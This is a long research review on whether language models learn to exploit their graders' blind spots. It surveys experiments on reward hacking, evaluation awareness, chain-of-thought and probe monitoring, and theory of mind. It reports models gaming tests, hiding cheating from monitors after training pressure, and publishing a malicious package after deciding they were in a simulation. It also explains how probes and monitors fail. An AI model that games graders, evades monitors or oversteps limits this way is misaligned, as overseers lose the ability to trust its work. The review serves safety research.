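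A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible, and warns against treating reward-seeking as the only alternative to habit. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like that of a model driven to perform well in training and evaluations. If that is right, separate habits explain older models' misbehavior better than newer models'.

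### Do models behave differently when a score is at stake?

The Hugging Face break-in made an existing puzzle more pressing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score, yet some programmers who use it daily say they never see it cheat. A model that pursued reward everywhere would be nearly useless to them, because it would keep searching for a grader when there was none.

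One explanation is that models behave differently in graded episodes, which are tasks that look as if they will be scored. A proponent of this idea reported that when Claude models worked in a loop that returned a numerical score, they fixated on the number and exploited its flaws. When the prompt instead presented the same criteria as a description of what the user wanted, with no score, the models used sensible judgment. The proponent presented this comparison as an anecdote and called for proper tests.

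One of the metagaming researchers answered that models also hack fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that experiments on beliefs about graders show models adapting to what they think the grader rewards. The proponent accepted that models do this but still disagreed about how widely. Other critics pointed to supervision, since graded training tasks tend to be long and unattended, while everyday use involves short exchanges and frequent correction. People who leave agents running for hours report much more cheating. An experiment would have to vary the score and the supervision separately to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a model that changes its behavior when it sees a score needs to recognize only that an evaluator exists, not where that evaluator errs.

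Betley proposes a mechanism for the change, the split-personas account, which builds on Anthropic's persona selection model. The persona selection model treats a language model as something like an actor who can play many characters, including the helpful assistant. According to Betley, reinforcement learning teaches the model which character earns reward in which context. An environment that rewards hacking pushes the model toward hacking both in general and in contexts similar to that environment. Other training cancels most of the general push, but part of the context-specific push remains.

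Fine-tuning experiments show that a model's behavior can depend on context in this way. Qureshi describes an experiment in which the researcher Owain Evans mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes in a model's training data. The model generally behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. It is hard to see what belief about an evaluator could explain this.

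The account also gives a possible reason to discount some of what models write about their circumstances. In a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then went ahead after deciding that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the authorities that certified its connections. The authorities were genuine. Betley suggests that if hacking the real internet sometimes earned reward in training and never lost any, training would strengthen the conclusion "this is a simulation" whether or not it was true.

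Models' remarks about graders could have the same origin. "The grader would want this" may be an excuse that lets an otherwise well-behaved character do what earned reward. Betley gives this only about a 30% chance of explaining the observed behavior, but if it is right, it would weaken the main evidence for the tracking view, which is these remarks. Betley also imagines training a model to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, whenever a prompt contains the word "banana". Betley argues that the model would learn the rule without at any level imagining a grader who likes short answers about bananas.

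Betley acknowledges that the account is far from proven, and that without the excuse hypothesis it doesn't explain why models mention graders more as training proceeds. One reply to the essay reports that by the end of training, reasoning about graders was associated with higher reward, even where there was no misbehavior to excuse. This favors the simpler explanation that such reasoning is useful.

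The same reply cites an Anthropic experiment that both sides can use as evidence. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of real reward hacks. The resulting model took whatever action it believed would score well, including harmful and deceptive ones, but appeared aligned when nothing suggested it was being graded. Its behavior differed by context, as Betley would predict, and within graded contexts it acted on its beliefs about reward.

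One proposed test would distinguish the accounts more clearly. Researchers would train a model to use very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe, then ask it what the grader wants. If the model had learned the rule as a fact about the grader, it should be able to report the rule.

A narrow habit can't easily explain o3's behavior in the toy environment, where the late checkpoint acted on the reward hint even when it had to decode the hint first. That checkpoint also exploited the hint more often than the other checkpoints under every rewording of the instructions, although the rates varied considerably.

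Some readers concluded that o3 sought only reward on the current task. One of the metagaming researchers replied that nobody could tell, because a model with longer-term aims might follow the same hints during training. A critic objected that such a model would avoid revealing itself so easily, and the researcher answered that being caught in a toy test would have almost no consequences for it. Whatever its motive, o3 used information about the grader's preferences that it had only just read, so a fixed habit can't explain its behavior.

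### What behavior alone reveals about motives

Developers of the most capable models usually withhold the weights and the full chain of thought, so outsiders must infer motives from behavior. Gerson and Aditya tested how far such inference can go with GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, using games that the models could win by tampering with the software. In the main game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, a win added 10 points and a draw or loss subtracted 1. The model first played a practice game against a very strong opponent. In the official game, it could cheat or buy hints that gave the best move.

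The hints offered a legitimate way to win, and their price could vary. Gerson and Aditya ran each model 20 times at each price and calculated:

hint share = runs with a hint ÷ (runs with a hint + runs with a hack)

For all three models, the hint share fell roughly linearly as the number of points deducted for a hint rose. At 11 points, where winning with a hint is no better than losing, they almost never used one. Gemini 3 Pro cheated most readily and GPT-5 least in both chess and tic-tac-toe. Three weaker models often used hints even at 11 points. Without the hint option, hacking rates were close to either 0% or 100%, which hid the differences in how readily the models cheated.

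Cheating in the stronger models varied with the points they stood to lose, unlike a fixed habit. But a model that was only maximizing points should never have spent any on a hint, since cheating took none. Gerson and Aditya raise the possibility that the models weighed points against some reluctance to cheat, but they don't settle the question.

They also looked for the moment in a run at which the outcome was decided. Since an interface doesn't let outsiders restart a model in the middle of its reasoning, they resampled whole actions, such as a command and its result. The effect of an action is a difference between two averages:

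effect of action i = (hint share when the model continues after action i) − (hint share when it continues from just before action i)

They applied this to four runs of o3, with 20 continuations from each point. In the runs that ended in cheating, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's source code, which made cheating more likely. The attempt always failed because the code was compiled, so o3 can't have learned anything about the opponent from it. The attempt and the cheating may have had a common cause in o3's reasoning, but the available summaries of that reasoning weren't enough to tell. GPT-5 showed no comparable pattern.

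The method established that certain actions and prices changed how often the models cheated, but not why. Gerson and Aditya state that they proved nothing about the models' cognition. The game also didn't require the models to estimate anyone's blind spots, because they could find the exploit by reading the game's code, as they had been told to do.

### Evaluators that the model knows only from a description

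The two views make different predictions about an evaluator that has never scored the model. Suppose a coding model has learned to exploit a test suite that ignores negative numbers. An experimenter then tells the model that a new suite checks negative numbers but ignores empty inputs. The new suite hasn't scored anything yet, so selection has had no chance to adapt the model to it. If the model has only a habit, it should keep mishandling negative numbers or stop exploiting altogether. If it tracks its evaluators, it should switch to mishandling empty inputs.

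Some results count against the strictest version of the habit view. In one setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to complete a set of tasks, one of which had an empty instruction file. The prompt explained that a loose check would confirm only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the checking code and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist, exploiting the weakness the prompt had described. However, models also invent answers when nobody has described a check to them. To show that the description caused the invention, one would need to find that the model stops inventing the summary when the prompt describes a strict check instead.

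A failure to transfer would also be ambiguous, because the model may not believe the description it is given. Losing the practice game made o3 cheat and buy hints more often than winning it did. When Gerson and Aditya merely told o3 that it had won or lost, the difference mostly disappeared. A model that ignored a described blind spot might be unable to use such information, or it might not have believed the description. A fair test must confirm that the model believes the description before counting a missing exploit as evidence of habit.

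## The view that these estimates cannot yet be read reliably

A test like that depends on knowing what the model believes, and every method of finding out has a known weakness. Skeptics about measurement can accept that models estimate what their evaluators will miss, but they doubt that these estimates can be measured reliably yet, because a model with such an estimate and a model without one could produce the same chain of thought, probe score and answer to a direct question.

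### What the chain of thought leaves out

The strongest evidence for reading the chain of thought comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o look for cheating by a stronger model being trained on coding tasks. The model had found two hacks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused the tests to be skipped. Both leave a recognizable string in the code, so the researchers could count them afterwards. GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the chain of thought along with the model's actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions and final outputs.

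Some of the reasoning that GPT-4o flagged was about a blind spot. In one transcript, the model noted that the tests checked only a certain function, and that it could "fudge" the task by making another function always return true. But the 95% figure covers only two hacks, both of which a text search can find. Nobody had a complete list of other hacks, so the share of those that GPT-4o missed is unknown.

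The researchers then trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted a submission as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The model soon learned to cheat, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught nearly every case. In another run, the researchers rewarded the model only if the monitor also found nothing suspicious. This model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but still at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The model would write reasonable-looking notes about which files to check, then change a test so that it passed trivially.

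After training like this, a model's silence about the tests is not evidence that it has stopped exploiting them. The hacks were simple, though, and Baker and colleagues expect complex ones to be harder for a model to carry out without reasoning about them openly.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extend the result to other monitors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, they penalized a small model whenever a probe or an AI judge detected cheating. The model wrote no chain of thought, so this doesn't repeat the earlier experiment, but it learned to evade both monitors. It fooled the judge with explanations and reassuring printed messages. It evaded the probe at first by using cheats that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe misclassified them.

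Developers have also applied a much weaker version of this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some of its graders had been able to see the chains of thought of models in training. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the scores those graders gave, and a general measure of how well the reasoning reveals behavior stayed fairly constant. The reviewer considers this moderately strong evidence that the training did no important damage.

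But a small effect could go unnoticed. If 0.1% of the affected transcripts mention a misaligned goal and the grader marks down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the general measure stays the same. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed concerning remarks of this sort.

Remarks about graders are about as rare as those in that scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, quotes Anthropic's estimate that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. Slight training pressure could remove such remarks without changing any broad measure. Anthropic has accidentally trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for three earlier models and about 0.1% for Opus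 4.8. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that these accidents may hide ways in which current models game their training and evaluations.

Other 2026 results are more reassuring. OpenAI finds that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to follow simple instructions in its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, while it answered hard questions. It often failed, and it scored among the lowest of the Claude models tested on controlling its reasoning. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out either. This wouldn't follow if Opus 4.8 failed on purpose, which Mowshowitz suggests checking.

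Anthropic also trained two copies of the model's base version, one on the original math reasoning and one on a paraphrase of it. The copies performed about equally well, so the original wording probably contained little hidden information useful for solving the problems.

These tests concern deliberate concealment and mathematics. A model could also think about its grader without writing the thought down, not to hide it but because it has no need to write it. The tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* don't settle whether this happens. When Anthropic ran part of that suite on Opus 4.8, it measured how often the model wrote out a known solution path to a math or physics problem. The model needs those steps to reach the answer, but it may not need to write out a guess about what a grader will accept.

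A model sometimes explicitly states its estimate of what an evaluator can check. In a biological-risk evaluation, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training couldn't fully satisfy two requirements at once. It favored the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader would certainly mark an error there but probably couldn't verify the other. Transcripts like this can show that such reasoning occurs, but not how often.

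### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can find information about a grader simply because the prompt contains it. If a prompt states that a nurse will review the answer, a probe can probably recover the word "nurse" from the activations, even if the model has never worked out what a nurse would overlook.

Even information that the model has worked out may have no effect on its behavior. Suppose an activation has two components, h₁ for how confident the answer sounds and h₂ for who will grade it, and the rest of the network uses only the first:

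next word = f(h₁)

A probe that reads h₂ identifies the grader perfectly, but changing h₂ would not change a single word of the answer.

The labels used to build a probe can create another false result. Say that researchers train a probe to predict which answers a rater accepted, and the rater likes long, confident answers. Any language model probably represents length and tone, so the probe can combine them:

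predicted acceptance = w₁ × length + w₂ × confidence

The weights w₁ and w₂ come from the rater's verdicts, which the researchers supplied. The probe has learned the rater's preferences, but the model itself may never have combined the two quantities.

Prompts have a similar problem. Anthropic builds one of its probes for evaluation awareness from a single pair of sentences. One describes an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the other an AI having a conversation with a user. The difference between the activations for the two sentences should reflect testing, but also simulation and whatever else the extra words add.

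Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) show in *U-Space* that a probe can score well while measuring something other than its intended target. They mainly study uncertainty, but they also built a readout for reward hacking from 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response does the task and the other games the stated scoring rule. For example, one cheating response explains photosynthesis in jargon, then adds that the explanation deserves a high score for clarity.

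The researchers fed these ready-made responses to three models and recorded the activation at the end of each. Using 70 of the pairs, they averaged the difference in activation between cheating and genuine responses, then translated it into words with a method that estimates which words an activation pushes the model toward. The words included "absurd" and "ridiculous" for Gemma 4, "joke" and "fake" for Magistral 1.1, and "grotesque" for Qwen3.5. For each model, they built an axis from the top fifteen words and used it to score the other 30 pairs. In another test, they rebuilt the axis without any of the pairs that used one cheating method, then scored those pairs.

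The scores below are AUROC values, which give the percentage chance that a random cheating response scores higher than a random genuine one. A value of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| What was scored | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | 92.6 | 91.9 | 90.2 |
| New cheating methods | 96.9 | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| New methods, using response length alone | 60.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

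These scores are high, and length explains little of them. But the axis worked best on cheats that read as absurd, such as strings of jargon or sentences addressed to the judge, and worst on plausible invented citations and excessive politeness. Braun and colleagues conclude that the axis doesn't detect an intention to cheat. The models also hadn't chosen to cheat, since they were processing text that someone else had written.

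This is a serious limitation for studying blind spots, because a human evaluator is most likely to approve a cheat that looks ordinary. An average score can hide the problem. Suppose 80% of the cheats in a test look strange, and the probe scores 98 on those but only 60, little better than guessing, on the ones that look ordinary. Its overall score is still 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60 = 90.4.

When Braun and colleagues steered models along their uncertainty axes, the models became hesitant and less confident even on simple questions, so those directions do affect behavior. Their reward-hacking test only reads the axis, so it does not show whether the models use it.

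Interventions can mislead too. Anthropic suppressed three directions linked to evaluation awareness in an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8. Misaligned behavior rose moderately, and the model mentioned being tested less often. For comparison, Anthropic also suppressed arbitrary directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing these also increased misbehavior and reduced mentions of testing, mostly by less, but one reduced the mentions about as much as the evaluation-awareness directions did. All of the steering made the model's output worse. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the network in any way rather than from removing awareness of the test.

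### Asking the model

A question about a grader gives the model information about the person asking. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and someone who asks whether a grader has weaknesses probably expects to hear about some.

Wording has affected models' reports about themselves. Anthropic interviewed its models about their own circumstances, with some interviewers leading them toward positive answers and others toward negative ones. The direction of the leading changed Opus 4.8's rating of how it felt by 0.35 points, and changed the rating of every earlier model tested by more than 0.9. Newer models may be harder to lead, at least on this subject. But a model can also give a consistent answer because it learned that answer in training.

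Asking a model directly whether it is being tested can also make it more likely to suspect a test. One researcher who compares such methods reported that the reasoning model R1, when asked, labeled 70–80% of the real-world prompts in one dataset as tests. The best method the researcher had found without access to the model's activations was to let the model respond first, then ask it an open question about the user's motive without mentioning evaluation. Another model then checks the answer for signs that the first model suspected a test.

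Concept poisoning tests a model without asking it directly about the concept of interest. Researchers fine-tune the model to associate that concept with something meaningless, then check for the meaningless thing. In the example its inventors give, developers add stories to the training data in which people who meet friendly AIs wear green and evil robots drive blue cars. They then regularly ask the model for its favorite color and check whether the answer changes from green to blue. A misaligned model would know to lie about being misaligned, but it might not realize that its choice of color reveals this.

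The inventors tested this by training GPT-4.1-mini to reply rudely whenever a trigger word appeared, then training it to begin its response with "TT" whenever it was given a rude text. Although they never trained it to connect "TT" with its own rudeness, the probability of "TT" rose when the trigger was present, and that probability predicted rude replies with an AUROC of 78.7. The probability didn't rise in a control model that had learned to connect "TT" with excessive enthusiasm.

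The method did less well on evaluation awareness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on general discussions of evaluation and deployment, so that it connected "esk" with the first and "elm" with the second. They then classified a prompt as real use if

P("elm") − P("esk") > d

where P is the probability that the response starts with that token and d is a threshold they tuned. This matched their own labels about 65% of the time. One of them later reported a similar rate using the ordinary tokens "eval" and "deploy".

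The training also changed what the researchers wanted to measure. In a related experiment, models trained on many texts about evaluation became much more aware of it than the original model was. The researchers later moved on to other projects. Applying the method to graders' blind spots would probably mean training a model on many texts about reviewers who miss errors, which might teach it to look for such reviewers.

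### The 5% figure for Claude Opus 4.8

The most direct evidence of unstated reasoning about graders in models comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and recorded its activations at fifty random points in each. A natural language autoencoder, which can make errors, turned each activation into a short description. A Claude-based classifier then labeled each description by whether it reflected reasoning about a grader.

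In about 5% of the episodes, it found grader awareness that the prompt hadn't suggested and the model never put into words. In 0.5% of all episodes, a second classifier judged that the model was adapting its behavior to game the grader. The 0.5% figure includes episodes in which the prompt mentioned grading, and many of those cases may be harmless.

Anthropic thinks the 5% could be too low, because the method examines only a small fraction of each transcript. It could also be too high. If one flagged description is enough to count an episode, and the method wrongly flags just one description in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in fifty readings is

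1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If the errors are independent, such an error rate could produce nearly the whole figure without any grader awareness. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the awareness isn't just an artifact of the autoencoder, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

Mowshowitz compares the 5% with the 0.1% of episodes that contained stated speculation and concludes that most grader awareness goes unspoken. But the 0.1% covers only speculation that departed from the task's intent, while the 5% covers any reasoning about a grader. A published critique of the system card instead compares the 0.1% with the 0.5% for gaming, but calls even this comparison loose.

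The critique describes three possible explanations for the result, and the published data aren't enough to tell which is correct. The activations may reveal widespread reasoning about graders that chain-of-thought monitors can't see. They may instead contain something that only resembles the idea of a grader, in which case the tool meant to catch what the chain of thought leaves out is itself unreliable. Or the awareness may be real but mostly harmless.

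The critique goes too far in suggesting that awareness of graders continued in the activations after the model stopped speculating about them openly. Open speculation appeared early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear cases in the final model. The 5% is an average over training, so it can't show whether unspoken awareness continued, grew or disappeared along with the open speculation.

### What agreement would have to look like

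A defender of measurement can reply that several weak instruments are better than one, but how much better depends on whether their errors are independent. In an invented example, an instrument gives a positive reading for 70% of the models that represent a blind spot and 20% of those that don't. A positive reading then multiplies the odds that a model represents the blind spot by 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, which raises a 10% starting chance to 28%. Three positive readings from instruments with independent errors raise it to 83%. If all three instruments respond to the same misleading cue, their readings together raise it only to 28%.

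Wong and colleagues found that the independence of a monitor's mistakes matters in practice. They simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, and these limited cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. The real monitors made systematic mistakes, which the model could learn to exploit.

Current instruments are far from independent of the models they measure. One objection in the critique of the Opus 4.8 card is that an earlier Claude model summarized the training transcripts and a variant of it conducted some of the behavioral audits. Related models may agree because they share assumptions. The 5% figure has the same weakness, because a Claude-based classifier judged descriptions of Claude's own activations.

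In its study of how Opus 4.8 regards its own situation, Anthropic found that emotion probes, the tone of the model's answers and the model's own ratings all suggested that it was slightly less positive than its two most recent predecessors. Three agreeing measures are better evidence than one, but all three could reflect the same trained way of talking about the subject. Anthropic notes that its emotion probes also respond to surface wording.

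Agreement between methods would be more convincing if it held when the evaluator changed, as in the example of the two tax answers. When the specialist replaces the hurried rater, a probe for acceptance and the model's own forecast should both change about as much as actual approval does, for both the honest and the polished answer. The methods should also agree on individual cases, because two methods can give the same overall rate while flagging different episodes. Finally, changing the probed direction should alter both the forecast and the model's choice of answer clearly more than changing arbitrary directions does.

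Researchers also need cases where they know the right reading. Anthropic describes one in which Opus 4.8 was asked to describe an image that wasn't there. The model invented a description and never acknowledged the missing image in its chain of thought, but a component of its activations associated with missing attachments was active. Anthropic could check that reading because it knew there was no image.

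For blind spots, researchers could create the known case by adapting the contrasting documents of Højmark and colleagues. They could train one copy of a model on documents that describe a flaw in a grader and another copy on documents that omit it, then test which instruments can tell the copies apart. Some of the flaws should allow cheats that look ordinary, such as a plausible false citation, because the U-Space readout was worst at detecting those.

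## Whether models can tell what a particular person knows

To track an evaluator, a model has to work out what the evaluator knows or believes and keep this separate from what the model itself takes to be true. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. If models lacked it, training could not teach them to track their evaluators, though they could still exploit graders out of habit. Most tests of this ability use short stories or stated beliefs and do not involve grading.

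### Beliefs that someone states

The easiest case is a person who says outright what they believe. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions. In one of its tasks, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answered no when X was false. They recognized a false belief 80.7% of the time when it belonged to a third person, but only 54.4% when it was the user's own. The researchers later extended the tests to 24 models. James Zou, who led the work, reported in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that even reasoning models were still inconsistent.

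A follow-up suggests that much of this failure came from models answering the wrong question. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open models on the task, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was higher for false claims. In 43% of a sample of responses, the models used their reasoning mainly to check whether the claim was true. On false claims, those responses were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others.

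Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction not to check the facts. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for verbs such as "believe" and "think", while an instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37%. A one-line instruction is unlikely to have taught the models a new ability, so they could probably already separate the user's belief from the truth.

The same confusion could make an acceptance estimate misleading. A model asked whether a rater will approve an answer may instead report whether the answer is correct. An experimenter might then conclude that the model represents nothing about the rater, when it had only misinterpreted the question.

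### Beliefs that a model has to infer

Evaluators rarely say what they believe, so a model would have to infer it. The classic test is a false-belief story, in which someone moves an object while a character isn't looking and the model must predict where the character will search. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on such a task. GPT-5 put nearly 100% of its probability on the container that fitted the character's belief, even when told that the object was elsewhere. Human adults did worse in one respect, because knowing the object's true location made them rate the character as 11 points more likely to look there. This effect is called the curse of knowledge. GPT-4o put between 43% and about 77% on the right container, depending on the condition.

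*OmniToM* (2026) has models label the beliefs in a story. When labeling the source of a mental state, GPT-5 scored between 74 and 90 out of 100, depending on the type of task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but may no longer do so after small changes to a test's format. It also reports that a model which correctly predicts someone's mental state in words doesn't always act on the prediction. A model could therefore describe a rater's blind spot accurately when asked, but not use that knowledge when writing for the rater.

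### Decoding another party's beliefs

A model's written answer doesn't reveal what the model represents while producing it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for a character's beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher and labeled both whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

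| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

This design prevents a probe from succeeding by detecting only whether the statement is true, since that probe would be right about Noor's belief just half the time. Detecting only whether Noor saw the swap would do no better, and neither would adding the two facts together, because what each fact implies about Noor's belief depends on the other. A linear probe can only add, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already combined the two facts.

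Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

To check whether the model uses this information, the researchers steered the best heads toward the state in which the character believes something false. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while steering in random directions left it at 33%. Its accuracy on stories where the character was right fell from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The steering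 seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were.

Later work has confirmed that such probes work and has made their results harder to interpret. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used the same method to decode characters' beliefs from models that process images as well as text. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that irrelevant changes to the prompt shift the decoded beliefs of others, while the representation of what is actually true stays fairly stable.

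Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a more exact account of the mechanism. They used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another to see which parts changed the answer. The part that stored a color was not specific to beliefs, since replacing it changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. A separate part, active at the point of the question, determined whether the model reported the color Anna believed or the real one.

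To test this second part, which they call a router, Steele and colleagues copied it from a prompt about someone's belief about a different color into one where the model had been giving the real color of Anna's cup. The model then gave the color Anna believed the cup was, and never the color from the other prompt. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy about the character's belief from 96% to zero, while removing random components of the same size had almost no effect.

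In their experiments, a linear probe at the word for the color distinguished belief from reality perfectly. But the component that stored the color there played no part in choosing between them, so anyone relying on the probe would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place.

The models also responded to what a character could see. When the researchers changed which of two painters an observer had watched, Qwen2.5-7B changed its inference about the observer's belief in 99% of cases. Three 3-billion-parameter models failed a related test, and three models of about 7 billion parameters passed it. Models far smaller than those that developers now train against graders can therefore keep track of one person's view of one fact. But these tasks use a few fixed templates, and the text always states who saw what. A rater's blind spots are harder to infer because the prompt doesn't state them.

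### Decoding a user's education

A model might infer what a person knows from traits such as age and education. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether LLaMa2Chat-13B represents a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable conversations with real users, so they had language models play users with assigned attributes. For education, they generated 4,500 conversations with users who had some schooling, a high school education, or college or beyond.

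After each conversation, Chen and colleagues appended an unfinished sentence, "I think the education of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at its end. The best probe identified the user's education level in 96% of held-out conversations. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text.

The researchers also trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message and used them for steering. For each attribute, they steered the model's answers to 30 questions toward opposite kinds of user and had GPT-4 match each answer to the kind of user it suited. For education, GPT-4 matched all 30 pairs correctly. Some of the changes were unwelcome. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the model mentioned direct flights, but when steered toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it responded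 that there were none.

The 96% is much less impressive than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalyzed several well-known probing results by asking how well a simple classifier could do with the input text alone. This score is the floor, and the best possible score is the ceiling. A probe's accuracy then becomes a share of the distance between them:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

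A classifier that only counted short sequences of text scored 92% to 98% on Chen and colleagues' attributes, which left almost no room for a probe to do better. Every one of their reading probes fell within the classifier's margin of error. The role-played users had been written to reveal their attributes, so, as Garg points out, the probe scores can't show whether the model has an internal picture of its user. Consistent with this criticism, the original paper reports that GPT-4 couldn't conclusively determine a user's education from the conversation unless the user stated it. The probes may therefore have been relying on habits of the models that wrote the dialogues.

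Some probes do well under Garg's method. Probes trained to tell true statements about numbers from false ones scored up to 97% when tested on translations between Spanish and English, while the text classifier scored 49%. The best probe therefore recovered (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the text classifier's accuracy and perfect accuracy.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used Chen and colleagues' unfinished sentence on users who either stated a demographic attribute or did not, and its probes reached 100%. Probes can score that high if the model simply recognizes a stated attribute, so a higher score wouldn't have helped Chen and colleagues.

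Garg's criticism does not undermine the steering results, which are the better evidence that something like a user model affects what LLaMa2Chat writes. But a direction that makes answers suit a college graduate may control vocabulary and tone without representing anything the graduate knows. Education is also only a rough indicator of blind spots, since two raters with the same degree can differ in whether they look up a citation.

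### Truth and what Bob would answer

Mallen and colleagues came closer to the evaluator problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned a character called Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They knew both the true answer and Bob's answer to every question, which is rarely possible with a real rater.

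They then trained linear probes on prompts that named Alice and applied them to prompts that named Bob. On Alice's prompts, the true answer and the character's answer are always the same, so a probe could have learned to read either, which is the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator. On Bob's prompts, the two answers differ, and the probes usually recovered the truth even though the model gave Bob's wrong answer. The probes worked best in the middle layers, and they still worked on questions harder than those in their training data.

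A model can evidently represent the correct answer while giving the answer a particular person would give, and a simple probe can distinguish the two. This is encouraging for attempts to read a correctness estimate from a model that is trying to please a rater. But the researchers deliberately trained the models to make Bob's errors, which followed a consistent rule, whereas a human rater's mistakes depend on mood, time and subject. Bob also answers questions himself, so a model that can imitate him would still have to work out which of other people's answers he would approve.

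### Predicting other people's mistakes

No published study appears to have asked models to predict which errors a particular human or model judge will miss and then checked the predictions against that judge's verdicts. Beigi and colleagues asked only about a limited evaluator in general. The closest evidence comes from education, where teachers can use predictions of students' errors.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. They compared the estimates with real students' results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the questions in the right order of difficulty and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. The average was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, and GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models' estimates matched each other more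 closely than they matched the students' results, and the advanced models tended to underestimate how hard students found the questions.

GPT-5 could set its own knowledge aside in a false-belief story but had trouble doing so when judging what students would find hard. The story states exactly what the character missed, whereas an exam question doesn't describe the students, so the model has to supply its own knowledge of how people go wrong. Role-play helped somewhat. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over several assumed levels of student ability raised its correlation to 0.47. Models released since GPT-5 may also do better.

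*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested a more specific skill, predicting which wrong answers students choose on multiple-choice questions. The models were moderately good at predicting the most common wrong answer, but most did no better than chance at predicting the least common one. Being able to predict common errors could still help a model a lot in misleading a rater, since it needs only one error that people often make.

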